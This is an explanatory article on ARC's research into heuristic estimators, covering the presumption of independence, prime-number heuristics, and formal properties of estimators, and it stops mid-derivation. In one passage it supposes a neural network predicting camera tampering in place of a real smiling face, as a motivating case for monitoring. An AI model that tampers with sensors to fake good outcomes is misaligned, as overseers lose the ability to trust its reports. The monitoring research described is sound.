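# Heuristic estimators and the presumption of independence

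## What a heuristic estimator is

A heuristic estimator is a hypothetical algorithm for making best guesses about mathematical quantities. It takes a precise definition of a quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns an estimate that reflects those arguments. A further argument may change the estimate. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) introduced the concept in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* and asked whether anyone can find an algorithm that makes such estimates well. All three worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on keeping powerful AI systems in line with human intentions.

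Mathematicians and physicists make guesses of this kind all the time. They estimate how common some type of prime number is, or how fast heat spreads through a room, long before anyone can prove an answer, and they are often right. But nobody has written down general rules for telling the sound guesses from the spurious ones.

### Guessing a number that is already fixed

The sixth digit after the decimal point of √101 is 5. Nothing about it is random, but someone who has not calculated it can still assign probabilities to its possible values. A person who had to bet would have no reason to favour any digit over another, so a sensible choice is to give each of the ten digits a probability of one tenth. The expectation (or expected value) of a quantity is the average of its possible values, each weighted by its probability. Here it is the average of 0 to 9, or 4.5. This figure describes what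 the person knows about the digit, and Christiano and colleagues speak of a "subjective expected value".

A coin toss illustrates the same point. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, imagine someone who makes a coin, picking its probability of heads, p, at random between 0 and 1, and then tosses it. Someone who knows only this procedure should put the probability of heads at one half. Someone who also knows p should say p, and someone who saw the coin land should say 0 or 1. None of them is mistaken, even though they give different answers about the same toss. With the digit of √101, unlike the coin, the person guessing already has all the information, since the definition of √101 determines the digit, and lacks only the computation. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, treats this problem as part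 of the broader study of how to form reasonable beliefs when limits on computing power, information or communication rule out perfect ones.

Among existing programs, a heuristic estimator most resembles a proof verifier, which takes a formal statement and a purported proof and returns true, false, or a question mark. The question mark means that the purported proof is invalid, which leaves the statement as open as before. A proof verifier keeps returning a question mark until someone supplies a valid proof, however strong the circumstantial evidence is. A heuristic estimator always returns a number, even when it has received no arguments.

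A proof verifier needs only one valid proof, because that settles the question for good. Heuristic arguments are not conclusive, so a heuristic estimator takes a set of them to combine. For example, Alice may have a reason to think a statement true while Bob has a reason to think it false, and the estimate should take both into account. Like a verifier, the estimator does not search for arguments itself, so its output can be only as sophisticated as the arguments that people or other programs give it. These arguments can include proofs. If one proves that a quantity lies between two bounds, the estimate should also lie between them, and in that sense a heuristic estimator would be a generalised proof verifier.

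The usual notation is G(Y | Π), where Y is the quantity, Π is the set of arguments, and G stands for "guesser". The 2022 paper used an E with a tilde on top, where the E stood for expectation. Christiano and colleagues changed the letter in 2024 because a heuristic estimate is like an expected value in some ways but not others.

They also give a small example of how an estimator should behave. Let Y be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120, twenty digits in all. With no arguments, the estimate should be 20 × 4.5 = 90. Suppose someone then shows that the first digit is 5, perhaps by checking that 101 lies between the squares of 10.049875 and 10.049876. The estimate becomes 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. The next digit, from √102, is 4, and computing it brings the estimate back to 90. With all twenty computations, the estimate equals the true value, 78.

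An argument can narrow down a digit without determining it. A cruder calculation might place √101 between 10.049875 and 10.049879, which leaves 5, 6, 7 and 8 as candidates. Their average is 6.5, so the estimate for the whole sum rises from 90 to 92. The argument is good even though it moves the estimate away from 78.

### The presumption of independence

In the digits example the estimator only had to add, which is easy because the expectation of a sum is always the sum of the expectations. Products are harder to estimate. Suppose that A and B each equal 0 or 1, and that their definitions are so complicated that nobody can prove anything about either. One half is a reasonable guess for each, but what is a reasonable guess for the product AB, which equals 1 only if both do?

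Christiano and colleagues first describe a deliberately bad estimator. It accepts only proofs of upper and lower bounds, and returns the midpoint between the best bounds so far. The best provable bounds on AB are 0 and 1, so it returns one half for AB, which is 1 only when A and B are both 1. It also returns one half for each of the other three cases: A is 1 and B is 0, A is 0 and B is 1, and both are 0. Exactly one of the four cases must hold, so the estimates should add up to 1, but they add up to 2.

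The sensible answer is one quarter, which is one half times one half. Two events are independent when learning that one has happened does not change the probability of the other, and the probability that both happen is then the product of their probabilities. Similarly, if two quantities X and Y are independent, then E[XY] = E[X]E[Y], where E means expectation. In general the two sides may differ, and the difference, E[XY] − E[X]E[Y], is the covariance of X and Y. It is positive if X and Y tend to be high together, and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low.

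The presumption of independence is the rule that, when nothing is known about how X and Y are related, E[X]E[Y] is the best guess for E[XY]. This means assuming that their covariance is zero until there is a reason to think otherwise, since there is no more reason to guess a positive covariance than a negative one. Christiano and colleagues credit the mathematician Terence Tao with stating the rule in nearly the same form in 2012. They want a version that is precise enough for a computer to apply and that handles partial knowledge, such as when three quantities must be estimated together but only their pairwise relations are known. Logicians have already formalized proofs, and they regard finding such a rule as the largest obstacle to doing the same for heuristic arguments.

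### Fifteen billiard balls

The 2022 paper gives a physical example that shows the power of the presumption and how it fails. Fifteen perfectly elastic balls lie on a frictionless table, two metres by one, divided by a line into two squares. The balls start at random positions in the left square, each moving at one metre per second in a random direction. The problem is to estimate the probability that most of them are on the left after 20 seconds.

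The state of the table consists of 60 numbers, since each of the 15 balls has two coordinates of position and two of velocity. The starting arrangement is easy to describe as a probability distribution over those 60 numbers. After a few collisions, the distribution becomes very hard to describe, because each ball's position depends on which others it has hit.

The heuristic calculation keeps track of how a ball's own position and velocity are related, but treats different balls as independent. It therefore needs only one distribution over four numbers, which applies to every ball, instead of a distribution over 60. The calculation moves this distribution forward in many short time steps. Between collisions, a ball travels in a straight line and bounces off the cushions. To allow for collisions, the calculation treats the other 14 balls as fresh draws from the same distribution, and works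 out how often one of them would strike a ball in a given state and what velocity would result. Each ball's probability of being on the left approaches one half exponentially fast, and is extremely close to it by 20 seconds. The calculation then presumes independence once more and treats the balls as 15 fair coins, so the answer is about 50%. The amount of computation does not grow with the number of balls, so it would be the same for 10²⁰ gas molecules, which no one could simulate individually.

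But suppose that every ball sets off almost exactly parallel to the dividing line, each in its own lane. The balls never collide, so all 15 stay on the left. The probability that a single ball starts out straight enough to keep to its lane for t seconds shrinks roughly as 1/t, and the probability for all 15 shrinks as 1/t¹⁵. An exponentially shrinking quantity eventually falls below this, so at late times this arrangement accounts for most of the remaining bias towards the left. The heuristic calculation leaves out this case because it treats each pair of balls as having a new chance to collide at every moment. The answer of "about 50%" still holds, but an estimate of how far the true probability lies above 50% would be too small by an enormous factor at late times.

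Such estimates have two sorts of uncertainty. Christiano and colleagues call the first chance. In the digits example, if the twenty digits behave like independent random draws, their sum will typically be within about 13 of 90, so a true value of 78 is not surprising. The estimator can output this spread in advance. The second is defeasibility, the possibility that a new argument will overturn one of the independence assumptions and change the estimate, as happens in the example of the up-and-down balls. The estimator's probabilities don't include defeasibility, so even a conclusion with a probability of 1 remains open to revision.

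A proof that an estimate is accurate would remove the second kind of uncertainty, but the billiard table suggests why we usually can't find one. This type of estimate would be badly wrong for any physical system that gives rise to complex life, so the proof would have to show, among much else, that life rarely evolves in the system. For a large and interesting system, that looks far harder than making the estimate.

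### Why not simply run it many times?

An obvious alternative is to simulate the table a few thousand times and count. This is called sampling, or the Monte Carlo method, and it doesn't require assuming that the balls are independent. Christiano and colleagues compare sampling with heuristic estimation on boolean circuits. A circuit is a fixed sequence of simple operations (gates) on values that are each 0 or 1. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. Each gate takes its inputs from earlier in the sequence, and the last gate gives the output. The task is to estimate how often a given circuit outputs 1 when its inputs are random.

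Sampling is a poor way to estimate very small probabilities. For example, SHA-256, a function widely used in cryptography, can be computed by a circuit and outputs 256 bits. If we treat the inputs of every gate as independent, we can quickly estimate that each output bit is 0 half the time and that all 256 are 0 with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶. With sampling, it would take about 2²⁵⁶ runs to distinguish a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹².

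Sampling works very well for estimating ordinary probabilities. If a circuit outputs 1 on each of 1,000 random inputs, it almost certainly outputs 1 most of the time. Christiano and colleagues grant that this is more convincing than a heuristic argument for the same conclusion, because sampling leaves no consideration to overlook. But they object that it does not explain why the circuit outputs 1. They give the example of a circuit that is cryptographically scrambled, so that it computes the same outputs but its workings become unreadable. Sampling gives the same estimate as before, while a short proof that the circuit always outputs 1 would require unscrambling it first, because the proof depends on how the circuit works. They suspect that a heuristic argument can also depend on how the circuit works without being as certain as a proof, though they admit that they cannot make this idea precise.

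The procedure would explain just as little if it were deterministic, as proofs are. The random inputs can be replaced with the values f(0), f(1), f(2) and so on, where f is a pseudorandom function, meaning a deterministic function whose outputs no feasible test can distinguish from random ones. Computer scientists strongly believe that for some such functions the resulting average converges on the right answer for every circuit.

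A circuit's definition determines facts about its structure, which in turn determine its outputs. A deductive estimate, which ARC now usually calls a mechanistic one, works forwards from the definition. Sampling works backwards from some of the outputs, assuming that whatever produced them will produce similar ones elsewhere. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example in which the two methods give different answers. A crude argument gives an average output of 0 for some function of n bits, but a check of 100 inputs finds an output of 1 every time. A sampler would report an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator should report 100/2ⁿ, which is practically zero, because the check establishes the output for only 100 of the 2ⁿ inputs and the estimator has no argument that connects them to the rest.

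On its own, this looks unreasonable. ARC replies that if the function really does always return 1, there is a short explanation of why, and the estimator will give the right answer once it receives that explanation. This is a mathematical conjecture, and the case for mechanistic estimates depends heavily on it.

No one has a formal definition of "mechanistic". In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer of ARC offers the working rule that one should never assume unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. The rule covers a whole neural network, any part of it, and anything computed from it, but it allows random choices about what to examine. Winer's example is the share of numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, that have an even number of prime factors. Each such number scores +1, every other number scores −1, and the average score is estimated by checking m numbers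 picked at random. A sampler divides the sum of the m scores by m, whereas a mechanistic estimator can start from a guess of zero, treat the scores of different numbers as unrelated, and divide the same sum by 2³⁰.

ARC's interest in heuristic estimators comes from machine learning. Developers learn what a neural network does mainly by sampling, which means running it on many examples, but this works poorly for failures too rare to turn up in a test. *Competing with sampling* gives the example of an output that is catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Catching such an output by sampling would take around 10¹⁸ runs, while someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate its probability with about three million runs. ARC also wants explanations of a network's outputs. A network might predict that a camera will show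 a smiling face because it predicts a smiling person in the room, or because it predicts that someone will tamper with the camera, and Christiano and colleagues hope that a deductive estimator could tell the two apart. The explanations need not be readable by humans, and could be as large as the network itself. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who came back to run ARC in 2026, gave it roughly a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

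## Heuristic arguments about primes and equations

Heuristic arguments are easiest to check in number theory, because a computer can count primes or search for solutions to an equation and compare the result with the guess. Mathematicians have made such guesses about primes for more than a century, and most of these guesses rest on the presumption of independence.

### Twin primes

Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. According to the twin prime conjecture, there are infinitely many of them. A heuristic argument can estimate how many lie below a given number N.

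By the prime number theorem, about one in ln x of the numbers near x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near a million, that is about one in 14. In 1936 Harald Cramér used this density to model the primes as a random set, which includes each whole number x from 3 upwards with probability 1/ln x, independently of the others. If a statement is almost certain to be true of this random set, we have reason to expect it to be true of the primes.

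In the Cramér model, x and x + 2 are both in the random set with probability about 1/ln²x, so there should be roughly N/ln²N twin pairs below N. This number grows without limit as N grows, so the twin prime conjecture holds with probability 1 in the model.

The same reasoning applied to pairs (x, x + 1) also predicts about N/ln²N prime pairs, and infinitely many with probability 1. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only consecutive primes. Christiano and colleagues use this example to illustrate defeasibility, since noticing parity overturns a conclusion that had probability 1.

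They also quote two rules from Terence Tao's 2012 blog post on the abc conjecture, a claim about the prime factors of a, b and a + b. Tao's "basic heuristic" is the presumption of independence. Under his "advanced heuristic", if events have some obvious correlation but no other suspected correlations, we should expect them to behave as if they were independent once we account for whatever causes the obvious one.

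For pairs of primes x and x + 2, the independence estimate is off because of divisibility by small primes, and we can correct it one prime at a time. The chance that a prime p does not divide a random x is 1 − 1/p, and the same is true for x + 2, so independence would give (1 − 1/p)² for both. For odd p, x must avoid two of the p possible remainders, so the actual probability is 1 − 2/p. For p = 2, x and x + 2 are either both odd or both even, so the probability is 1/2 rather than 1/4. For each prime, we multiply the estimate by the actual probability divided by the one independence gives. This factor is 2 for p = 2, 3/4 for p = 3, 15/16 for p = 5, 35/36 for p = 7, and in general 1 − 1/(p − 1)² for odd p.

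The product of all these factors is about 1.32. Number theorists write it as 2C₂, where C₂ = 0.660... is the twin prime constant. The corrected estimate for twin primes is 2C₂N/ln²N, which G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood conjectured in the 1920s. For the pairs (x, x + 1), the factor at p = 2 is zero, so the same correction reduces the estimate to zero.

There are 440,312 twin prime pairs below 100 million. The formula N/ln²N gives about 295,000, and the corrected formula gives about 389,000. Most of the remaining shortfall arises because N/ln²N applies the density of primes at the top of the range to all the smaller numbers. If we instead add up 1/ln²x over the whole range, the Cramér model predicts about 333,530 pairs and the corrected version predicts about 440,368, only 56 too many.

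Counts over short stretches are less regular. Between 10,000 and 10,100, the corrected estimate is about one and a half pairs, but there are four. If pairs turn up independently, the chance of finding four or more is about 7%, so the excess needs no explanation. But Christiano and colleagues say that a correction that changed the Hardy–Littlewood estimate for large N would be a major surprise. Ben Green, Tao and Tamar Ziegler have proved that the corresponding estimates are right for some other patterns, such as evenly spaced runs of primes.

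### Fermat's equation and Euler's

Fermat's last theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s, is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. In 1971 Paul Erdős and Stanisław Ulam replaced the nth powers with a random set of numbers of about the same density, and proved that the analogous statement is almost surely true. Christiano and colleagues work out the probabilities for each n.

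For a fixed a and any b no larger than a, aⁿ + bⁿ lies between aⁿ and 2aⁿ, a range of aⁿ whole numbers. Exactly a of these have the form aⁿ + bⁿ, one for each b. About (2^(1/n) − 1)a of them are nth powers cⁿ, because c can run from a + 1 up to 2^(1/n) times a. If having the form aⁿ + bⁿ is independent of being an nth power, the expected number of solutions to aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for this a is the product of these two counts divided by aⁿ, or about (2^(1/n) − 1)/aⁿ⁻².

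The last step is to add this up over all values of a. For n = 2, every a contributes the same amount, so there should be many solutions, and there are, beginning with 3² + 4² = 5². For n = 4, the contributions shrink so fast that the probability of any solution is only 2.8%. The probability is 0.14% for n = 5 and 0.005% for all larger n combined.

Further arguments revise the 2.8%. The smallest a that contributes is 6, because for smaller values the range contains no fourth power. The only fourth power between 6⁴ and 2 × 6⁴ is 7⁴, or 2,401. Subtracting 6⁴ leaves 1,105, which lies between 5⁴ and 6⁴ and so is not a fourth power. This rules out a = 6 and lowers the estimate to 2.3%. Multiplying a, b and c by the same number turns one solution into another, so it is enough to search for solutions without a common factor, which lowers the estimate to 1.4%. Fourth powers and sums of the form a⁴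 + b⁴ are both more common near the bottom of the range, which makes a match more likely and raises the estimate to 1.7%. Fourth powers always leave a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 5, which raises it again, to 2.2%. Considering other divisors leads to similar adjustments, some up and some down.

Checking more cases has a much larger effect, because nearly all of the probability of a solution comes from small values of a. After a modest number of checks, the heuristic argument gives a 99.99% chance that the equation has no solutions for any n above 3.

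For n = 3 the argument fails. The expected number of solutions for each a is about 0.26/a, and the sum over a grows without limit, though very slowly. The heuristic therefore predicts that solutions exist with probability 1, and that there are about three with a and b up to a million. A search finds none. Under the heuristic, the chance of this is about 5%, which is suspicious but not decisive.

The reason is an algebraic identity. If a³ + b³ = c³, then

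(a⁹ + 6a⁶b³ + 3a³b⁶ − b⁹)³ + (−a⁹ + 3a⁶b³ + 6a³b⁶ + b⁹)³ = (3abc(a⁶ + a³b³ + b⁶))³.

One solution would therefore generate another with about nine times as many digits, which would generate a third, and so on. The estimate assumed that solutions for different values of a were independent, but they are as far from independent as possible. A more careful analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way. There is no small solution, so there are none at all, and the probability of a solution drops from 1 to 0. Noticing the identity takes far less mathematics than proving Fermat's last theorem.

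In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions in positive whole numbers either. There are about N³ ways to choose a, b and c up to N, and very roughly one in N³ numbers of the size of their sum is a fourth power. Each doubling of N should thus add about the same small number of solutions, so there should be infinitely many of them, very thinly spread. Noam Elkies disproved Euler's conjecture in 1988, more than two centuries later. Roger Frye then found the smallest counterexample:

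95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴.

The same rough count gives the same answer for a³ + b³ = c³, because there are N² pairs (a, b) and each has about a 1 in N² chance of giving a solution. The heuristic was right about Euler's equation but wrong about Fermat's with n = 3, and the count gives no way to tell the two cases apart. Christiano and colleagues regard the cubic equation as unusual, and expect that there are normally some solutions when the basic heuristic predicts a few.

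### Where the Cramér model breaks

The Cramér model also makes wrong predictions that are harder to spot than the one about consecutive primes. One concerns short intervals just above x whose length is a fixed power of ln x, such as ln³x. In the model, once x is large enough, every such interval contains very nearly the expected number of primes, which is ln²x for an interval of length ln³x. In 1985 Helmut Maier proved that this is false for the real primes, whatever the power. However large x gets, some of these intervals have too many primes by a fixed percentage, and others have too few.

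Small primes are again the cause. Let P be the product of all primes up to some bound, and consider intervals of equal length that start at P, 2P, 3P and so on. The number kP + r shares a factor with P exactly when r does, so the small primes rule out the same positions in every interval. For some lengths, slightly more positions survive than expected under independence, and for others slightly fewer. On average the primes are spread evenly over the surviving positions, so some intervals must have a corresponding surplus or deficit of primes.

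János Pintz pointed out a different conflict in *Cramér vs. Cramér* (2007). In the model, the number of primes up to x typically differs from its expected value by about √(x/ln x). In the early 1920s, years before he proposed the model, Cramér had shown that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, the real difference is typically smaller by a factor of about √ln x. Up to 100 million, for example, the model's typical difference is about 2,300, and the real one is about 750. Pintz showed that essentially every model that treats the numbers as independent has the same defect.

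The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the number of primes up to x never differs from the expected total by much more than √x. The Cramér model supports this claim, since its random fluctuations stay within that limit. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge released an AI-generated proof of the hypothesis, written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified both the statement and the 17-million-line proof. The model's prediction about the hypothesis was therefore correct, but its prediction about the typical deviation is contradicted by a result of Cramér's that no longer depends on assuming the hypothesis.

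William Banks, Kevin Ford and Tao proposed a better model in *Large prime gaps and probabilistic models* (2023). For each prime p up to a certain bound, one of the p possible remainders is picked at random, and every number that leaves that remainder when divided by p is removed. The numbers that remain are treated as the primes, so there is no separate random choice for each number. The bound has to be about x^0.56 to match the density of the real primes near x.

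Under this procedure the prime 2 removes either all the odd numbers or all the even ones, so two consecutive numbers never both survive. An odd prime p leaves both x and x + 2 in place with probability 1 − 2/p, which is the Hardy–Littlewood correction. In some places the numbers removed by the small primes also line up as they do in Maier's intervals. Cramér expected the largest gaps between primes up to x to be about ln²x, but the new model suggests at least 1.12 ln²x.

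### Chebyshev's bias

Every prime except 2 leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4, and there is no obvious reason for either to be more common. In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that 3 is slightly ahead. Below 100 million, 2,880,950 primes leave a remainder of 3 and 2,880,504 leave a remainder of 1, a difference of 446. Remainder 1 first takes the lead at 26,861, but it is rarely ahead. According to Christiano and colleagues, 3 is ahead among the primes below N for more than 99% of values of N, measured on a logarithmic scale.

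Mathematicians took many decades to find the explanation. The natural presumption is that the two remainders balance in a count of prime powers, rather than of primes alone, where a prime counts as 1, its square as 1/2, its cube as 1/3 and so on. The theory behind the Riemann hypothesis describes this count directly. The square of every odd prime leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, so for the totals to balance, more primes must leave a remainder of 3. The 1,228 odd primes below 10,000 have squares below 100 million. At 1/2 each, these squares add up to 614, so the expected average lead is about 614, which is comparable to the observed 446.

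The explanation works only if the two totals balance closely enough. The squares cause a shift of roughly √x/ln x, which larger random-looking fluctuations would hide. A generalized form of the Riemann hypothesis rules out such fluctuations in the count of primes with a given remainder, as the original hypothesis does for the count of all primes. When Christiano and colleagues wrote in 2022, the generalized form had heuristic support but no proof. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes Alpöge's work as a proof of the generalized form and expects people to need some time to digest it. The two communities' certificate covers only the original hypothesis, but Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that two independently written proof checkers accepted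 the full proof, which has five main theorems.

The main assumption behind the explanation of Chebyshev's bias is therefore now a theorem, but the most precise figure for the bias still depends on another assumption. In 1994 Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak calculated that 3 is ahead 99.59% of the time, again on a logarithmic scale. They assumed the generalized hypothesis, and also that there are no unexpected algebraic relations among the frequencies of the fluctuations. The generalized hypothesis does not imply this second assumption.

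Christiano and colleagues cite Chebyshev's bias as an example of how mathematicians usually find a reason for an unexplained numerical regularity, even when they cannot prove it.

The twin prime conjecture still appears to be unproven, and nobody knows how to derive it from the generalized Riemann hypothesis. *A human set a new mathematical record. Then AI came for it* (Mackenzie, 2026) covers a dispute from September 2026 over OpenAI's work on a record related to the conjecture.

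### Why a list of models is not an estimator

To see how widely such arguments apply, Christiano and colleagues took a random sample of the 105 pages in Wikipedia's category of unsolved problems in number theory. They thought they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. The Cramér model was enough for about 30%, and a count like the one for Fermat's equation was enough for about 6%. The remaining arguments had to be devised for the particular conjecture. They think a specialist could find convincing arguments for more than 90%. They also warn against taking these numbers too seriously, because they were judging their own arguments and couldn't test how often someone could argue just as convincingly for a false conclusion.

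A heuristic estimator built from the Cramér model, the count for equations and other random models that work would be limited, because each model covers a narrow range of questions and none covers the billiard balls or SHA-256. Christiano and colleagues would prefer to derive the models from simpler principles. The density 1/ln x is a promising case. A number is prime if no smaller prime divides it, so if divisibility by different primes is independent, the density near x is the product of 1 − 1/p over all primes p below x. This gives an equation relating the density at x to the density of the smaller primes, and its solution is 1/ln x. But this derivation is also flawed, because the product over the actual primes is about 0.56/ln x. The assumption of independence therefore gives the right form but, taken literally, the wrong constant.

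The computer would also need a way to determine when each model applies. Number theorists usually trust the Cramér model only for "global" questions about the primes, and they decide which questions are global by informal judgment. Pintz's conflict concerns how many primes there are up to x, which looks as global as a question can be.

Correcting these estimates raises the same problem. The twin prime estimate improves if we require the random set to share some property with the real primes, such as containing no even numbers above 2. An obvious general rule is that we may prove any property we like of the primes and then treat them as a random set with that property. Christiano and colleagues point out that this rule would justify any conclusion.

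For example, the statement "either this set matches the primes exactly up to a million, or it contains nothing between 2,000,000 and 2,000,100" is true of the primes because its first half is. In the Cramér model, the first half has negligible probability, while the second has a probability of about 0.08%. If we require the random set to satisfy the statement, it will almost certainly do so by satisfying the second half. The rule would then lead us to conclude that there are no primes between 2,000,000 and 2,000,100, although 2,000,003 is prime. Any mathematician would dismiss this as a trick and accept the correction for even numbers, but nobody has written down a rule that distinguishes the two.

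## Rules a heuristic estimator should obey

Nobody could write down the algorithm, so in 2022 Christiano and colleagues listed properties that any acceptable heuristic estimator should have and asked whether an efficient algorithm could have all of them.

### Six properties

In this list, Π is any set of arguments, and X and Y are any quantities.

- Constants: if c is a number written out in full, then G(c | Π) = c.
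- Linearity: G(aX + bY | Π) = aG(X | Π) + bG(Y | Π) for any constants a and b.
- Respect for proofs: anyone with a proof that X ≥ 0 can turn it into an argument π such that G(X | Π) ≥ 0 whenever Π contains π.
- Irrelevant arguments: adding an argument that has no bearing on X does not change G(X | Π).
- Repetition and order: repeating or rearranging the arguments does not change G(X | Π).
- Presumption of independence: if nothing in Π gives a reason to think that X and Y are related, then G(XY | Π) = G(X | Π)G(Y | Π).

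The properties about irrelevant arguments and independence are informal, because nobody has defined "no bearing" or "a reason to think". The property about constants requires the estimate of 2 to be 2, but the estimate of 2 × 2 need not be 4 until an argument carries out the multiplication. Linearity and respect for proofs together imply a further rule, that quantities proved equal must have equal estimates. If someone proves that X and Y are equal, then X − Y and Y − X are both provably at least zero, so the estimates of X and Y must be equal.

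Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties. Their best candidate has all of them except respect for proofs, which it fails because it sometimes gives a negative estimate for a square.

Neyman later found an efficient algorithm for boolean circuits that satisfies linearity and respect for proofs. For circuits, linearity means that the estimate of how often a circuit outputs 1 is the average of the estimates with some input fixed at 0 and with it fixed at 1. Applying this rule to every input makes the estimate for a circuit with n inputs the average of 2ⁿ estimates, one for each setting of the inputs. Neyman's algorithm collects all the linear inequalities that the arguments prove, adds the equations that linearity requires, and finds numbers that satisfy them all.

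Linearity and respect for proofs are not enough to make an estimator sensible. Many sets of estimates may satisfy the same constraints, and an uninformative argument can change which set the algorithm finds. Neyman also proved that no efficient algorithm can have both properties and keep all its estimates of probabilities between 0 and 1, unless P = PP. This would mean that a fast algorithm could tell whether any given circuit outputs 1 on more than half of its inputs, which almost no computer scientist believes. A proof can force any particular estimate into the right range, but there are exponentially many estimates to correct.

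Neyman's version of respect for proofs covers only linear inequalities because a reasonable estimate can violate other proven constraints. Suppose someone proves that a circuit outputs 1 either less than a third of the time or more than two thirds of the time. One half is still a reasonable estimate, even though the proof rules it out as the true value.

### A test for spurious arguments

An estimator could have all six properties and still reject good reasoning, so Christiano and colleagues added a test based on examples. Each example is a quantity X together with an informal argument that X is about μ, such as the corrected count of twin primes. An estimator passes if someone can write the informal argument as a formal one, π, such that

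G(X | Π) ≈ μ for every set of arguments Π that contains π.

The test is demanding because it covers every set Π, and Π may include arguments designed to mislead. Its examples must be cases where a large revision would astonish experts, so that any argument that causes one is probably spurious. How close the estimate must stay to μ depends on the example. Anyone can find arguments that change the estimated chance of an all-zero output from SHA-256 by about 2⁻²⁵⁶, but a change of 2⁻¹²⁸ would be a major development in cryptography.

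A program could pass any fixed list of examples by having the answers built in. Christiano and colleagues therefore planned to keep a large private collection of examples for testing proposed estimators. They believed that every fully precise estimator anyone could then write down would accept spurious arguments for false conclusions.

### Merging two arguments

An estimator must also combine arguments that point to different answers. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with a directed graph of n points, called vertices. The edge from each vertex to each other vertex has a numerical weight, which is zero if the edge is missing. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route along the edges that visits every vertex once and returns to its start, and its weight is the product of its edges' weights. The problem is to estimate the total weight of all (n − 1)! such cycles. If weights can be negative, even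 finding the sign of the total is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. Computer scientists believe no efficient algorithm can do this.

The simplest estimate treats the edges of a cycle as n random edges. If W is the average weight of an edge, this gives S₀ = (n − 1)! Wⁿ.

Someone may then point out that a cycle leaves each vertex exactly once, which suggests replacing Wⁿ with a product of n averages, one for the outgoing edges of each vertex. The result, S_out, is correctly zero if some vertex has no outgoing edges. Someone else may point out that a cycle also enters each vertex exactly once, and the same calculation with incoming edges gives S_in.

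Both arguments are sound, but S_out and S_in can be far apart. Taking their average would be a mistake, since if either is zero because a vertex has no way in or out, the true total is zero too. Christiano and colleagues instead use the presumption of independence again. The first argument multiplies the original estimate by S_out/S₀ and the second multiplies it by S_in/S₀. If the two corrections are unrelated, both should apply, and the merged estimate is

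S₀ × (S_out/S₀) × (S_in/S₀) = S_in·S_out/S₀.

If one argument halves the estimate and the other divides it by three, together they divide it by six. This reasoning only works when all the weights are positive. When some are negative, the calculation totals the cycles with positive products and those with negative products separately, then subtracts one total from the other. This can cause large relative errors if the totals nearly cancel.

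For many kinds of random graph, the merged estimate is better than either S_in or S_out. But when a few edges are much heavier than the rest, it can be worse than even S₀. For example, a graph with ten vertices might have one edge of weight 1,000 and 89 edges of weight 1. The true total is about 40.6 million, and S_in and S_out are both exactly right. But S₀ is about 2.4 × 10¹⁶, so the merged estimate is about 0.07.

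To see what went wrong, imagine drawing ten edges at random, with heavier edges more likely to come up. The merged estimate assumes that "one edge leaves each vertex" and "one edge enters each vertex" are independent events. But the draw will usually pick the heavy edge several times, and a repeated edge makes both events fail at once. The remedy is to assume independence only among draws without repeats:

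P(in and out) ≈ P(in)P(out)/P(no repeats).

The merged estimate must therefore be divided by the ratio of the probability of no repeats to what that probability would be if all edges had equal weight. (The paper's text describes this step as multiplication, but its formula requires division.) In the ten-vertex example, this correction brings the estimate from 0.07 to exactly the true total. The probability of no repeats is generally hard to compute, so Christiano and colleagues estimate it by treating different edges as independent. They report that the corrected estimate is usually much better than S_in or S_out.

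### How good arguments can mislead

Christiano and colleagues deliberately left off their list the attractive property that a valid argument never makes an estimate worse. Suppose A, B and C each equal 1 or −1 and nothing more is known, so the estimate of A + B + C is 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C both turn out to be −1, the true sum is −1, and the proof has increased the error from 1 to 2.

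Bad luck caused the damage here, but someone who chooses which arguments to present can cause it on purpose. A sum of a million terms, each 1 or −1 with no visible pattern, is typically within about a thousand of zero. Someone who computes and presents only the positive terms can push the estimate to about 500,000. Every computation is correct, and nothing justifies changing the estimate of zero for the remaining terms.

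With infinite sums there is no limit to the damage. Consider

X = f(1)/1ˢ + f(2)/2ˢ + f(3)/3ˢ + ...,

where s is between 1/2 and 1 and each f(x) is 1 or −1, again with no visible pattern. If the signs behave like coin tosses, the sum is finite with probability 1. For s = 2/3 it is typically within about 2 of zero. But the positive terms alone add up to infinity, and so do the negative ones. Computing just the first thousand positive terms raises the estimate to about 17, and further terms can take it as high as anyone likes. An opponent can then bring it down again with negative terms, so the estimate never has to settle.

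One might hope that a debate would solve this problem, with one side arguing for a high value and the other for a low one. Christiano and colleagues show that it does not. Change the example so that f(x) is 2 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3. The average is still zero, but an argument for the high side now reveals a 2, while an argument for the low side reveals only a −1. The low side has more terms to choose from, and so can find its terms earlier in the series, where they count for more. The kth term equal to 2 comes at about x = 3k, and the kth term equal to −1 at about x = 3k/2. Each exchange of arguments therefore adds about

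2/(3k)ˢ − 1/(3k/2)ˢ = (2 − 2ˢ)/(3k)ˢ

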